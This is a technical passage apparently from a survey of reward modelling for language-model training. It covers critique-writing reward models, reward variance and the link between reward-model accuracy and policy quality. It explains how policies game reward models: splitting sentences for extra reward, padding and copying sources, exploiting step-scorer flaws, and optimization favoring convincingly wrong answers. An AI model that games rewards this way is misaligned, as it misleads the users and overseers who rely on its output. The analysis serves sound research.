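Rewarding each correct segment also rewards writing more segments. In the Everest example, each true and relevant sentence earns 0.8, so splitting the first sentence into "Edmund Hillary first climbed Mount Everest. Tenzing Norgay climbed it with him." earns 1.6 for the same information. An extra comma can create another part of a sentence worth 0.3. Averaging the rewards instead of adding them would not fully solve the problem, because a policy could still offset an error by adding trivially true sentences. Adding three of them to answer A raises its average factual reward from 0.17 to 0.33.

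Wu and colleagues do not report this kind of splitting or a test for it. The relevance model penalizes padding and repetition, and answers became only about 5% longer in training. But when the researchers removed the relevance model, answers became 76% longer than with all three reward models, the policy copied large parts of the source passages, and the completeness score rose from 0.27 to 0.74. Without the factual reward model, the policy gave short, direct answers that were often false. Each reward model limited how much the policy could exploit another, so the result depends on having a reward for every important kind of error and on choosing the weights well.

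In the toxicity experiment, the reward for each sentence was the toxicity score of the text before it minus the score of the text up to and including it. These differences add up to the change in toxicity over the whole text, so splitting a sentence in two can't increase the total reward.

The math scores create the opposite incentive because they multiply the step probabilities together. If a reward model gives every step a 98% chance of being correct, a solution with five steps scores 0.90 and one with ten steps scores 0.82. Lightman and colleagues note this slight bias against longer solutions. A policy trained on such scores could learn to combine several steps into one, which would make mistakes harder to locate. Using the lowest step score instead removes the direct penalty, and it reduced accuracy only from 78.2% to 77.6%.

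A policy can also exploit a step reward model's errors without changing the number of steps. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that policies trained directly on a step reward model's scores can exploit the model's regular flaws without reasoning any better. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* proposes replacing learned step scores with automated checks, so the method only works for steps with properties a program can verify.

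Training on revisions moves the problem to the model that writes or judges them. If the judge favors long answers, a critic can raise its utility by always asking for more detail. If a rater's comment is wrong, a capable model will put the mistake into the revised answer, and the policy will learn it.

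## Reward models that write a critique before scoring

Written criticism can also become part of the evaluator, as it does in a generative reward model. The score or choice then depends on the assessment as well as on the prompt and the answers. If c is one possible assessment, the probability that the model picks answer A over answer B is

P(A) = Σ P(c | prompt, A, B) × P(A | prompt, A, B, c)

where the sum runs over all possible assessments. There are far too many to add up, so in practice the model writes one, and its verdict may differ from one sample to the next.

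Writing a critique first might make the verdict more accurate because it adds computation. The model makes another pass through its network for every token it writes, and each pass can build on the text so far. Suppose a physics problem requires 50 × 4.18 × 12, and answer B gives 3009.6. In its critique, the model can calculate that 50 × 4.18 is 209 and that 209 × 12 is 2508, and then reject B. An ordinary reward model would have to detect the mistake in a single pass.

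An assessment can also list the prompt's requirements and check each one, so that the score can depend on them instead of on a general impression of length or polish. But the assessment can be wrong, and the model can give a score that doesn't follow from it.

### Early results from 2024

Ye and colleagues trained reward models on answers with critiques attached. A separate language model wrote a short critique of each answer in 5,000 human-labelled pairs. The same language model must also critique every new answer before the reward model can score it.

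Ye and colleagues tried six critics and three starting points for the reward model. The table gives RewardBench accuracy for some of them, as a simple average of the benchmark's four categories.

| Critiques written by | LLaMA2-7B base | Command 35B base | Command R 35B, already trained on preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.7% | 56.5% | 69.5% |
| LLaMA2-7B-Chat | 47.0% | 57.3% | 61.2% |
| Command R+ | 54.7% | 61.4% | 61.1% |
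| GPT-4 Turbo | 58.0% | 68.0% | 70.4% |

Poor critiques could make a reward model less accurate than it was with no critiques. When the reward model started from Command R, critiques from five of the six critics lowered its accuracy, and those from the sixth, GPT-4 Turbo, raised it by less than a point.

Ye and colleagues estimate that a preference pair with high-quality critiques can be worth 40 ordinary pairs, because 5,000 pairs with GPT-4 Turbo's critiques gave higher accuracy than 200,000 pairs without critiques. A pair with critiques from Command R+ was worth about 18. The comparison favors critiques because the reward model also receives a critique of every test answer, so part of the gain may come from GPT-4 Turbo's own judgment. To check for this, they had Command R+ score the test answers directly from 0 to 10. It got only 6.7% of the reasoning pairs right, but their method counted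 ties as errors. They did not run the check with GPT-4 Turbo, and they did not train a policy with any of the reward models.

Two other projects from 2024 had the reward model write its own critiques. In *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, Ankner and colleagues reported that this raised RewardBench accuracy by 4.65 percentage points for an 8-billion-parameter model and 5.84 points for a 70-billion-parameter one. It also improved win rates in best-of-n selection. Critic-RM, introduced in *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, improved accuracy by 3.7% to 7.3% over ordinary reward models and AI judges. Neither paper's main results involve a policy trained with the new reward model.

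### Learning to assess by reinforcement learning

Since then, reinforcement learning has become the main way to train generative reward models. Examples from 2025 include DeepSeek-GRM, J1 and RM-R1. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) describes DeepSeek-GRM as a generalist that handles several scoring formats and writes out the principles behind its scores. RM-R1 reasons about two answers before choosing one.

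A typical training step works as follows:

1. The reward model reads a labelled pair and writes several assessments, each ending in a choice.
2. A program gives an assessment a reward of 1 if its choice matches the preference label and 0 if it doesn't.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation.
4. It makes every token of an above-average assessment more likely and every token of a below-average one less likely.

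If six of eight assessments are correct, the average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each token of a correct assessment then gets a weight of 0.58, and each token of an incorrect one gets −1.73.

Reward models that write a critique before scoring do not always outperform ordinary ones. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares both kinds on seven benchmarks. The 7-billion-parameter RM-R1, which writes a critique first, averaged 57.6%, while the best ordinary model with 8 billion parameters averaged 68.7%. The 32-billion-parameter RM-R1 reached 70.4%, close to the 71.8% of an ordinary model with 70 billion. GPT-5, which was only prompted to act as a judge, scored 74.6%. Wang and colleagues conclude that generative reward models such as RM-R1 gain more from size than ordinary ones do. The evidence is thin because it includes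 only one large ordinary model, and the two kinds started from different language models and were trained on different data.

### Right choices with unsound critiques

Rewarding only the final choice can reinforce bad reasoning, because a model that guesses between two answers is right half the time and training then reinforces whatever it wrote before the correct guess. In an example from Wang and colleagues, two answers explain the causes of the French Revolution, and one wrongly attributes it mainly to the weakness of Louis XVI. The reward model wrote that both answers were factually correct and chose the accurate one for its structure. The choice was right, so training that rewards only the final choice would give this assessment full reward. A model that learns to judge by structure will choose wrongly when the inaccurate answer is better organized.

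A reward model could often make the right choice after writing an unsound critique. Suppose a sound critique always leads to the right choice and an unsound one does so half the time. If half of all critiques are sound, the model chooses correctly 75% of the time, and a third of its correct choices rest on unsound critiques. In mathematics, by contrast, faulty reasoning rarely produces the right number by luck, and Wang and colleagues found very few such cases.

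One study measured how often reward models choose the correct response but give a flawed critique. It used HelpSteer3-Preference because the dataset's raters had explained their choices in writing, and it counted a critique as flawed if its core arguments did not sufficiently match those in the human explanation. Among correct choices, 26.1% had flawed critiques for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.2% for the 7-billion-parameter RM-R1.

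Some of those critiques may have been sound. A reward model can give a good reason the rater didn't mention, and a rater's explanation isn't always the reason for the choice. In Wu's choice-blindness experiment, people justified answers they had rejected. Wang and colleagues checked the measure against 49 critiques they had labelled by hand. Comparing core arguments gave the right verdict on 45 of them with Gemini 2.5 Pro and on 42 with the cheaper GPT-5 mini. Asking these models directly whether a critique was correct gave the right verdict on only 36 and 24, respectively. But with so few examples, the accuracy of the GPT-5 mini comparison could be anywhere from about 73% to 93%.

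### Rewarding agreement with human critiques

The remedy that Wang and colleagues propose, called RM-NLHF, adds a bonus for critiques that resemble the human one:

1. GPT-5 mini extracts the core arguments from both critiques, ignoring minor complaints.
2. It counts the matches. Two arguments match if they make the same point, for or against the same answer.
3. It computes F1, which is twice the number of matches divided by the total number of arguments in the two critiques.
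4. An assessment with the wrong choice gets a reward of 0. One with the right choice gets 1, plus a bonus λ if F1 is above 0.5.

If the human critique makes two core arguments, a model critique that makes three, including both of these, has an F1 of 0.8 and earns the bonus. One that makes ten, including both, has an F1 of 0.33 and doesn't. Wang and colleagues first rewarded only the share of human arguments that the model found, and the model learned to write long lists of criticisms. Rewarding F1 instead prevented that, but after longer training the model began to repeat the same critique many times. They then told GPT-5 mini to check for repetition before scoring.

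Most preference datasets contain no human critiques. Of the 164,062 pairs used in the main experiment, only the 36,255 from HelpSteer3 had them. A second model, MetaRM, extends the bonus to the rest. It takes a pair and a critique and predicts the reward from step 4. In each training step, the reward model writes new critiques for pairs with and without human critiques. MetaRM is first trained on the new critiques for pairs that have a human critique, then predicts the bonus for the others, though an assessment with the wrong choice still gets nothing.

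MetaRM has to keep learning because the reward model's critiques change during training. When Wang and colleagues froze it, its accuracy gradually declined. They also hid the human critiques for half of HelpSteer3 to test how much human writing MetaRM could replace. With MetaRM covering that half, results were about as good as with human critiques for every pair. Giving the bonus only where a human critique existed, without MetaRM for the other half, did worse than giving no bonus.

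The bonus improved accuracy modestly. Wang and colleagues report an average of 64.8% for their 7-billion-parameter model, but its seven benchmark scores average 63.4%. The same model trained without the bonus averaged 61.6%, so the gain was about 1.9 points rather than the 3.2 implied by the published averages. Critiques from RM-NLHF also used words such as "incorrect" and "unusable" more often, while outcome-only training favored general praise such as "comprehensive" and "clear".

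A later rerun found almost no benefit from the bonus. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained RM-NLHF and an outcome-only model on the same 60,000 pairs. When both started from Qwen3-4B, RM-NLHF averaged 66.3% and the outcome-only model 65.9%. When both started from Gemma3-12B, RM-NLHF averaged 67.2% and the outcome-only model 67.4%. This suggests that the bonus helps only under some conditions, but it doesn't refute the original result, because Li and colleagues were testing a rival method and used less data.

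### Turning human critiques into rubrics

The reward model can learn from a bonus that a critique was poor, but not what the critique missed. EnGRICH keeps this information by turning critiques into rubrics, short lists of points that a good critique of a particular pair should make. It uses human critiques for 12,000 of its 60,000 training pairs.

Before the main training, Li and colleagues prepare two helper models. A large language model, Qwen3.7-Max, converts the human critiques into reference rubrics. The first helper learns to write such rubrics from the prompt and the two answers alone, so it can also write them for pairs that have no human critique. The second helper learns to label each point of a rubric as matched, missing or incorrect in a given critique. If m points are matched, u are missing and e are incorrect, the critique's score is

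score = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

A critique that matches two points, omits one and misstates one scores 4/7, or 0.57. Omitting the last point instead of misstating it would raise the score to 0.67. An assessment receives a reward of 1 plus half the critique's score if its choice is right, and 0 otherwise.

The rubric is also used when all eight assessments of a pair make the wrong choice. Their rewards are then equal, so the reward model learns nothing from the pair. EnGRICH picks one of the eight at random and has the reward model revise it using the rubric and the labels, but without seeing the correct choice. If the revision chooses correctly, it replaces the original, and the reward model learns to produce it without the rubric or the labels. With a critique score of 0.57, the revision would receive a reward of 1.29 and the other seven assessments 0. A revision only has to make the right choice,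 so a lucky guess can also replace the original. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a successful revision doesn't guarantee better evidence.

The rubric writer also keeps learning during the main training. It is rewarded when its rubrics give higher scores to critiques that led to the right choice than to those that led to the wrong one. For pairs with human critiques, its rubrics should also rank the critiques as the reference rubric does.

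EnGRICH averaged 69.2% on seven benchmarks with Qwen3-4B (3.3 points above outcome-only training) and 70.3% with Gemma3-12B (2.9 points above). The published UniRRM-14B, which was trained on different data, scored 71.2%. The next table shows the effect of removing one part at a time. The first two numeric columns are average benchmark scores.

| Version | Accuracy, Qwen3-4B | Accuracy, Gemma3-12B | Correct choices with unsound critiques, Gemma3-12B |
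|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 69.2% | 70.3% | 17.1% |
| No reward for the critique | 66.9% | 68.2% | 25.8% |
| No guided revision | 68.3% | 69.3% | 19.9% |
| Rubric writer frozen after preparation | 66.2% | 66.7% | 23.0% |
| Rubrics used only on pairs with human critiques | 67.2% | 67.4% | 22.1% |

Freezing the rubric writer reduced accuracy the most. With Gemma3-12B, it erased the entire gain over outcome-only training. Four fifths of the pairs that the rubric writer continues to learn from have only a preference label, so these ordinary labels contribute much of the benefit. But accuracy and critique quality both improved as Li and colleagues increased the number of human critiques from zero to 12,000 with the same 60,000 pairs. The helper that labels critiques barely improved, and the researchers suggest that an untrained model could replace it.

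GPT-5.5 judged critique quality by comparing each critique's core arguments with the human explanation, much as in the study of RM-NLHF. EnGRICH was trained on the same kind of explanation, so its lower share of "unsound" critiques may partly come from learning which points HelpSteer3's raters tend to mention. In a separate test that is less exposed to this problem, two other models used each reward model's critiques to revise answers to math, coding and general questions. EnGRICH's critiques consistently led to larger improvements, but each reward model also selected the answers to revise, so better selection may account for some of the difference.

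### Effects on selected answers and trained policies

Wang and colleagues used their reward models to choose among answers to programming problems, which could be checked by running the code. A single answer from the starting model was correct 77.1% of the time. Choosing with RM-NLHF raised accuracy to 81.0% for the best of four answers and 86.0% for the best of eight. Choosing with the outcome-only reward model lowered it to 75.8% for four answers and 75.0% for eight. Gains on mathematics were smaller, with 67.6% against 66.0% for the best of eight.

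They also trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with each reward model for 100 steps. Four AI judges compared the two policies' answers to difficult user requests and, on average, preferred the RM-NLHF policy 52.3% of the time and the outcome-only policy 39.4% of the time, with the rest ties. The margin ranged from 5.5 to 23.3 points across judges. The RM-NLHF policy wrote shorter answers, so a preference for longer answers doesn't explain the result.

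Li and colleagues ran a similar test, also for 100 steps, using Qwen3-4B-Instruct as the policy and building each reward model on Gemma3-12B.

| Reward model | IFEval (instructions a program can check) | AlpacaEval 2 (general requests) | Arena-Hard v2 (creative writing) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 84.8% | 39.6% | 15.2% |
| Outcome-only | 83.7% | 40.5% | 19.2% |
| RM-NLHF | 84.1% | 40.4% | 19.7% |
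| EnGRICH | 87.1% | 42.8% | 21.4% |

EnGRICH did best on all three, while RM-NLHF again differed little from outcome-only training. IFEval is the only one of these benchmarks that doesn't rely on an AI judge. If the evaluation used the standard 541 prompts, EnGRICH's policy followed the instructions on 12 more of them than the starting policy did. Neither study had people compare the trained policies.

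### The cost of writing

RM-NLHF and EnGRICH need their helper models only while training the reward model. In RM-NLHF, the helpers lengthened each training step by 26% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 17% for the 32-billion-parameter one, with the scoring running in parallel. Once trained, both reward models take about as much compute to run as other generative reward models of their size. In Ye and colleagues' approach, however, an external critic must write about every answer the reward model scores, even after training.

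Any generative reward model needs much more compute than an ordinary one during policy training. An ordinary reward model scores eight answers to a prompt by making one pass over each. RM-NLHF and EnGRICH compare two answers at a time, so they rank the answers in a double-elimination tournament, in which an answer drops out after two losses. Eight answers require 14 or 15 comparisons. At about 300 tokens per comparison, typical of the Qwen3-4B reward models in the study by Li and colleagues, this comes to more than 4,000 generated tokens per prompt. Their policy training used 64 prompts per step, so 100 steps would require the reward model to generate about 27 million tokens.

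## Whether a more accurate reward model trains a better policy

Training a policy with every candidate reward model takes a lot of compute, so developers usually choose between reward models by their accuracy on a benchmark. This accuracy measures only whether the reward model scores the preferred answer in each pair higher, and the answers may come from models quite unlike the policy. The pairs also stay the same while the policy changes, so accuracy on them doesn't measure how well the reward model will score the answers that the policy writes later in training.

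Experiments that compared policies trained with different reward models have given conflicting results. Lee and colleagues got policies of similar quality from reward models of quite different accuracy. In the EnGRICH study, the more accurate reward model produced the better policy, but Raychev and colleagues found that it usually produced the lower-rated one.

### How score gaps affect the speed of learning

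Razin and colleagues explain part of this by asking how fast a policy learns from a given reward model. They define reward variance, for one policy and one prompt, as the variance of the reward model's scores over the answers that the policy would write:

reward variance = average of (r(answer) − average r)²

Reward variance equals half the average squared score difference between two answers sampled independently from the policy. It is high when the reward model gives clearly different scores to the answers the policy is likely to write, and low when the scores are nearly the same. Unlike accuracy, reward variance depends on the size of the score differences and not on their sign.

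Their main theorem concerns the time that training needs to raise the average reward by a fixed amount. That time is at least proportional to

(average reward variance over the training prompts)^(−1/3)

Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises the minimum time tenfold. The bound applies to the true reward as well as to the reward model's own score. The bound doesn't depend on accuracy, so even a perfectly accurate reward model trains the policy very slowly if its reward variance is low enough. High variance, however, doesn't guarantee fast learning.

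Reinforcement learning changes an answer's probability by an amount that depends on how far its score is from the policy's average, so every change is tiny if all the likely answers score about the same. The proof also shows that the changes can't grow quickly once training is under way if the variance in scores is low.

A further theorem shows that, for a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for each possible answer, there is always a perfectly accurate reward model that trains it arbitrarily slowly and an almost completely inaccurate one that trains it fast. The inaccurate one can do this by scoring one very good answer far above all the others and ranking the rest in reverse. With 100 possible answers, it correctly orders at most the 99 pairs that include the good answer, out of 4,950, so its accuracy is no more than 2%. The policy still learns to write the good answer,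 and learns faster if it wrote that answer fairly often before training.

### Example: three answers and three reward models

Suppose a user asks why a script crashes. Answer A finds the cause and fixes it, answer B finds the cause but offers no fix, and answer C blames the wrong line. Their true quality is 1.0, 0.5 and 0. The policy starts by writing each answer a third of the time, so its average quality is 0.5. It computes these probabilities from one number per answer, called a logit, and a training update adds to each logit

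3 × probability of the answer × (its score − the average score)

where 3 is an arbitrary step size. The table shows the effect of one update with each of three reward models.

| Reward model | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Pairs in the right order | Reward variance | Average quality after one update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny gaps, no mistakes | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 3 of 3 | 0.0003 | 0.507 |
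| Wide gaps, B and C reversed | 1.0 | 0 | 0.2 | 2 of 3 | 0.187 | 0.652 |
| Wide gaps, A and B reversed | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0 | 2 of 3 | 0.187 | 0.522 |

The reward model that reverses B and C improves the policy about 23 times as much as the perfectly accurate one. Its mistake does little harm because A, the best answer, still has the highest score. The reward model that reverses A and B also improves the policy more than the accurate one at first, because it moves the policy away from C. But with enough training, the policy writes only B, and its average quality returns to 0.5. These two reward models have the same accuracy and the same reward variance, so those two measures are not enough to tell which mistake matters.

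With a KL penalty, the policy that learns slowly from the tiny-gap scores would remain worse however long it trained. At β = 0.1, the best policy under those scores produces A only 40% of the time, compared with more than 99.9% under the scores that reverse B and C.

Which reward model is better also depends on the policy. Suppose another policy writes A only 0.1% of the time and divides the rest about equally between B and C. For this policy, the reward model that reverses B and C has a variance of only 0.011, and most of that comes from the pair it gets wrong. One update with this reward model lowers the average quality from 0.251 to 0.214, while one with the accurate reward model raises it to 0.255. Razin and colleagues prove more generally that, for two suitably chosen families of starting policies, one reward model can train the first family quickly and the second arbitrarily slowly,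 while another does the reverse.

Multiplying the tiny-gap scores by 50 would solve the problem in this example, but in real training the algorithm estimates each change from a sample of answers, and larger scores also amplify the random error in that estimate. Razin and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that rescaling did not change the pattern of their results. They suggest training reward models to leave a larger margin between chosen and rejected answers, but how best to raise the variance remains an open question.

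### Experiments with reward variance

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward in place of people. They trained five reward models for a policy with 2.8 billion parameters, varying how many training prompts came with pairs of the policy's own answers. The other prompts came with pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. A sixth reward model ranked every pair as the true reward did, but the researchers had compressed the differences between its scores. They put all scores on a common scale before comparing variances.

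| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half and half | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on UltraFeedback answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect order, compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the perfectly accurate reward model with compressed scores raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training on less accurate ones. In the first couple of passes through the training prompts, training on one of the learned reward models worked better than training on the true reward. That advantage did not last, because with learned reward models the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell.

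After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation, at 0.94. These figures come from only six reward models, and Razin and colleagues built one of them to be accurate and slow, which lowers the correlations for accuracy. They warn that accuracy does not always correlate negatively with results. In the five ordinary reward models, variance and accuracy on the policy's answers also rose together, so we can't tell from those five which of the two affected the gain.

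Another experiment used four public reward models with scores from 65.4 to 90.9 on RewardBench, the forerunner of RewardBench 2, and several starting policies of up to 3 billion parameters. The reward model that produced the highest true reward varied from policy to policy. The one with the lowest benchmark score had the highest reward variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in the scores it assigned, but it was too inaccurate for this to lead to a higher true reward. High variance makes the policy quickly learn to produce whatever the reward model scores highly, including outputs it scores highly by mistake.

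### Similar policies from reward models of very different accuracy

*RewardBench 2* reports a larger set of training runs without a simulated true reward. The researchers trained 17 policies with PPO, each with a different reward model. All started from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model fine-tuned on demonstrations, which averaged 54.1 on nine benchmark tasks. The researchers also used these reward models to choose the best of 16 answers from that starting model on a partly different set of tasks. Random guessing would score about 25 on most of RewardBench 2, where one of four answers is correct.

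| Reward models | Number | Benchmark score | Policy after PPO | Best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu models, prompts matched to the policy's | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 59.5–60.7 | 48.0–53.8 |
| The same, but trained on flipped labels | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 38.0–56.4 | 20.8–49.8 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.5–56.4 | 54.7–56.4 |
| Built on Tulu, trained only on other prompts | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 57.0–58.5 | 49.2–50.0 |

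Among the nine well-matched reward models, benchmark scores varied by almost 19 points with no visible effect on the policy. The best policy came from a reward model that scored 55.5. Within this group, the correlation between benchmark score and policy result is about −0.26, which is indistinguishable from zero with nine cases.

Two features of the design could hide a benefit from accuracy. Each reported result is the best checkpoint from a set of training runs, so a reward model would not lose points for slower learning or for problems later in training. An average over nine tasks may also be insensitive to what a better reward model improves. A policy trained with DPO on the same kind of preference data scored 60.3, so all nine policies may have been close to the best score the starting model could reach with this data.

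The three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest benchmark scores of all 17, yet their policies were four to six points worse than those from well-matched reward models. One reward model built on Tulu and two built on Llama had the same training data, learning rate and number of passes. The Tulu-based one scored 68.0 on the benchmark and its policy scored 60.4, while the Llama-based ones scored 72.1 and 72.6 and their policies scored 55.8 and 54.5. Loosening the KL penalty did not close the gap. The mismatch occurs even within one model family, since Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct descend from the same pretrained model and differ only in their later training.

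In best-of-n sampling, by contrast, the three Llama-based reward models were the best of the 17 at choosing among the starting policy's answers. Across 113 reward models, the correlation between benchmark score and best-of-16 results was 0.87. The trouble with the Llama-based reward models therefore appeared only when the policy trained on their scores. The experiments don't identify the cause. It could be low reward variance, or these reward models may have judged the policy's answers less well once training had changed them. The researchers also found that reward models slightly favor answers from the model they were built on, which could pull the policy towards another model's style.

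They advise copying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model and applying it to a model from the policy's own lineage, instead of downloading the reward model. For a test of better labels, this means building both the old and the new reward model on the policy's own starting point. Otherwise a mismatch with the policy could easily outweigh the effect of the labels.

### Earlier studies of the link

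Three studies from 2024 had already cast doubt on whether a more accurate reward model trains a better policy. In the most striking, *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) reported that moderately accurate reward models trained better policies than the most accurate ones. They used the question-answering data that Wu and colleagues had collected for their marked-error experiment, with separate reward models for relevance, facts and completeness. They varied accuracy by stopping the reward models' training at different points.

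The evidence that moderately accurate reward models train better policies than the most accurate ones is weak. The policies were T5 models, the largest with under a billion parameters. Their answers were scored by other reward models rather than by people, with accuracies of only 69.6% to 77.8%, about the same as the best reward models used for training. If ten reward models trained equally good policies on average, the most accurate one would produce the top policy only a tenth of the time, so a top policy from a less accurate one doesn't show that moderate accuracy is better. Chen and colleagues call for tests with other datasets, larger policies and other kinds of reward model.

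They also compared the rewards that the policies received during training. For relevance and completeness, the reward model that trained the best policy gave more variable rewards than the most accurate one, consistent with the theory of reward variance, but for facts it gave less variable rewards. This is at most a hint, because variability over the course of training differs from variance over answers to one prompt.

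A second study, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024), used human votes to compare policies. Nine leading reward models each scored 16 answers per prompt for 8,000 prompts. For each reward model and prompt, the researchers took the highest-scoring answer as the chosen one and a randomly selected lower-ranked answer as the rejected one. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each reward model's pairs with DPO and put the nine resulting policies on Chatbot Arena, where users cast 12,190 votes without knowing which model was which.

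The policies' ratings ranged from 1172 to 1216, compared with 1178 for the untrained model. The best policy would be expected to beat the worst about 56% of the time, and four of the nine reward models produced no improvement. Accuracy on 16,038 human preferences from the same site predicted the ratings best, with a correlation of 0.77. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the ratings. A reward model's accuracy on its weaker kinds of prompt predicted the ratings better than its average accuracy did, with correlations of up to 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area.

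With nine reward models, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95, and Frick and colleagues picked this measure out of many after seeing the results. They chose the reward models from among the top scorers on RewardBench, so scores on that benchmark varied too little to predict much. Their training method, DPO on a fixed set of pairs, uses only how the reward model ranked the answers, so the size of the score gaps could not affect the outcome. They caution that PPO may need different qualities in a reward model.

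### A controlled test with flipped labels

The third study comes closest to testing label quality, because its reward models differed only in their labels. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on the same data with different shares of the labels flipped at random. Each in turn served as the true reward, with the other nine as imperfect substitutes, giving 90 combinations. They measured a policy's gain in true reward from training on the substitute, as a fraction of its gain from training on the true reward.

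Accuracy predicted this fraction, with a rank correlation of 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO, but substitutes with similar accuracy could give quite different results. The 90 combinations reuse the same ten reward models, so they provide less evidence than 90 independent tests. Random flips also don't reproduce the biases that real raters share, and PPO ran without a KL penalty.

Wen and colleagues also work out what accuracy should imply in the simplest case, where the reward model's score is the true reward plus independent noise and both follow a normal distribution. A fraction d of any rise in the score is then real on average, with

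d = variance of true reward / (variance of true reward + variance of noise)

They relate d to accuracy numerically, but the relationship also has a simple form, with the angle in radians:

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(√d) / π

| Reward-model accuracy | Real share of a rise in score (d) |
|---|---|
| 67% | 0.25 |
| 75% | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.65 |
| 90% | 0.90 |

Under these assumptions, raising accuracy from 75% to 80% is valuable because it would increase the real share of each gain in score from half to 65%. However, not all the reward models in the experiment followed the curve. In best-of-n sampling, some models with similar accuracy differed widely in how much of the gain was real, which suggests that their errors were not simple independent noise.

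### When accuracy predicts the result

Accuracy predicts results best when only the reward model's ranking matters. Best-of-n sampling keeps the top-scoring answer whether it leads by 0.01 or by 10, and Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal there. PPO and similar algorithms use the scores themselves to update the policy. This difference fits the high best-of-n correlations in *RewardBench 2* and the drop from 0.75 to 0.61 that Wen and colleagues found when they switched to PPO. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) argues that testing reward models only on benchmarks can hide badly calibrated scores, which may contribute to the weak link between benchmark results and policy results.

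One objection to these studies is that accuracy would predict the results of training better if it were measured on the policy's own answers. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with high accuracy on UltraFeedback answers but low accuracy on the policy's answers trained policies poorly and tended to cause reward hacking. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), accuracy on examples from the training set was also the more reliable predictor.

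Wen and colleagues' results are less encouraging. When they replaced the benchmark's answers with ones from the model they were going to train, the correlation with PPO results rose from 0.61 to 0.65, which is within the margin of error. For best-of-n, it fell from 0.75 to 0.64. The quality of the answers mattered more than which model wrote them. PPO results depended most on whether the reward model could tell a very good answer from a middling one, probably because PPO moves the policy towards its best answers. For best-of-n, telling a middling answer from a poor one was more informative. A sample of the starting policy's typical answers may contain few of the very good ones that the reward model will have to compare later in training.

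As Wen and colleagues rewrote more of the test prompts, reward model accuracy on those prompts became steadily worse at predicting PPO results. Testing more answers to each prompt improved the prediction, but for PPO the improvement largely disappeared when they held the number of human comparisons constant.

Very inaccurate reward models train worse policies. In *RewardBench 2*, the three reward models trained on flipped labels scored 41.4, 22.1 and 6.1, and their policies scored 56.4, 54.2 and 38.0, while policies trained with well-matched reward models scored about 60. The last of the three policies was far below the starting model's 54.1. Better labels should therefore help most when the existing reward model is poor. In that experiment, the benefit had disappeared once the reward model scored about 50, but this threshold would probably differ for other policies and tasks.

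### What better labels have to change

Better labels can improve the policy only if they change how the reward model scores answers that the policy writes. Suppose critiques help raters notice a flaw. The old reward model gave flawed and sound answers the same score, and the new one scores flawed answers one point lower. If the policy's answers to a prompt contain the flaw with probability p and are otherwise alike, the change adds p × (1 − p) to the reward variance. It also corrects the order of a fraction 2p × (1 − p) of the pairs that the policy would write.

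| How often the policy's answers have the flaw | Added reward variance | Pairs that now have the right order |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 2% |
| 30% | 0.21 | 42% |
| 100% | 0 | 0% |

On a benchmark where half the pairs test for this flaw, the reward model's accuracy would rise by the same large amount whether the flaw appears in 1%, 30% or 100% of the policy's answers. The policy would learn quickly only at 30%. At 1% it has little left to learn, and at 100% it never writes a sound answer that training could reinforce, even though the raters and the reward model now recognize the flaw. Demonstrations or corrected answers would be more useful at 100% than better preference labels.

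A developer can check for such changes before a full training run by using both the old and the new reward model to score several of the policy's answers to each training prompt. If few pairs of answers change order, especially among the best answers, and the score gaps are no wider once both sets of scores are on the same scale, the new labels are unlikely to produce a noticeably better policy at first. The check covers only the policy's current answers, and a flaw that appears in 1% of them can become common during training if the reward model scores answers with that flaw highly.

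## What happens when the policy is optimized against the better evaluator

Training reinforces answers that score highly, whether they are good or the evaluator overrates them. After enough training, overrated answers are more common in the policy's output than they were in the test set, so the evaluator's test accuracy overstates its accuracy on that output.

### How optimization selects for errors

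A hypothetical policy answers hard questions. Its answers are correct 10% of the time, plainly wrong 80% of the time and convincingly wrong 10% of the time. The evaluator approves 90% of the correct answers, 10% of the plainly wrong ones and 95% of the convincingly wrong ones, and the reward for each kind of answer is its approval rate. The table shows the best policy under the usual objective as the KL coefficient β falls and optimization becomes stronger.

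| β | Correct | Convincingly wrong | Plainly wrong | Evaluator approves | Evaluator is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 10% | 80% | 27% | 82% |
| 0.2 | 41% | 53% | 6% | 88% | 45% |
| 0.1 | 38% | 62% | under 1% | 93% | 37% |
| 0.02 | 8% | 92% | 0% | 95% | 11% |

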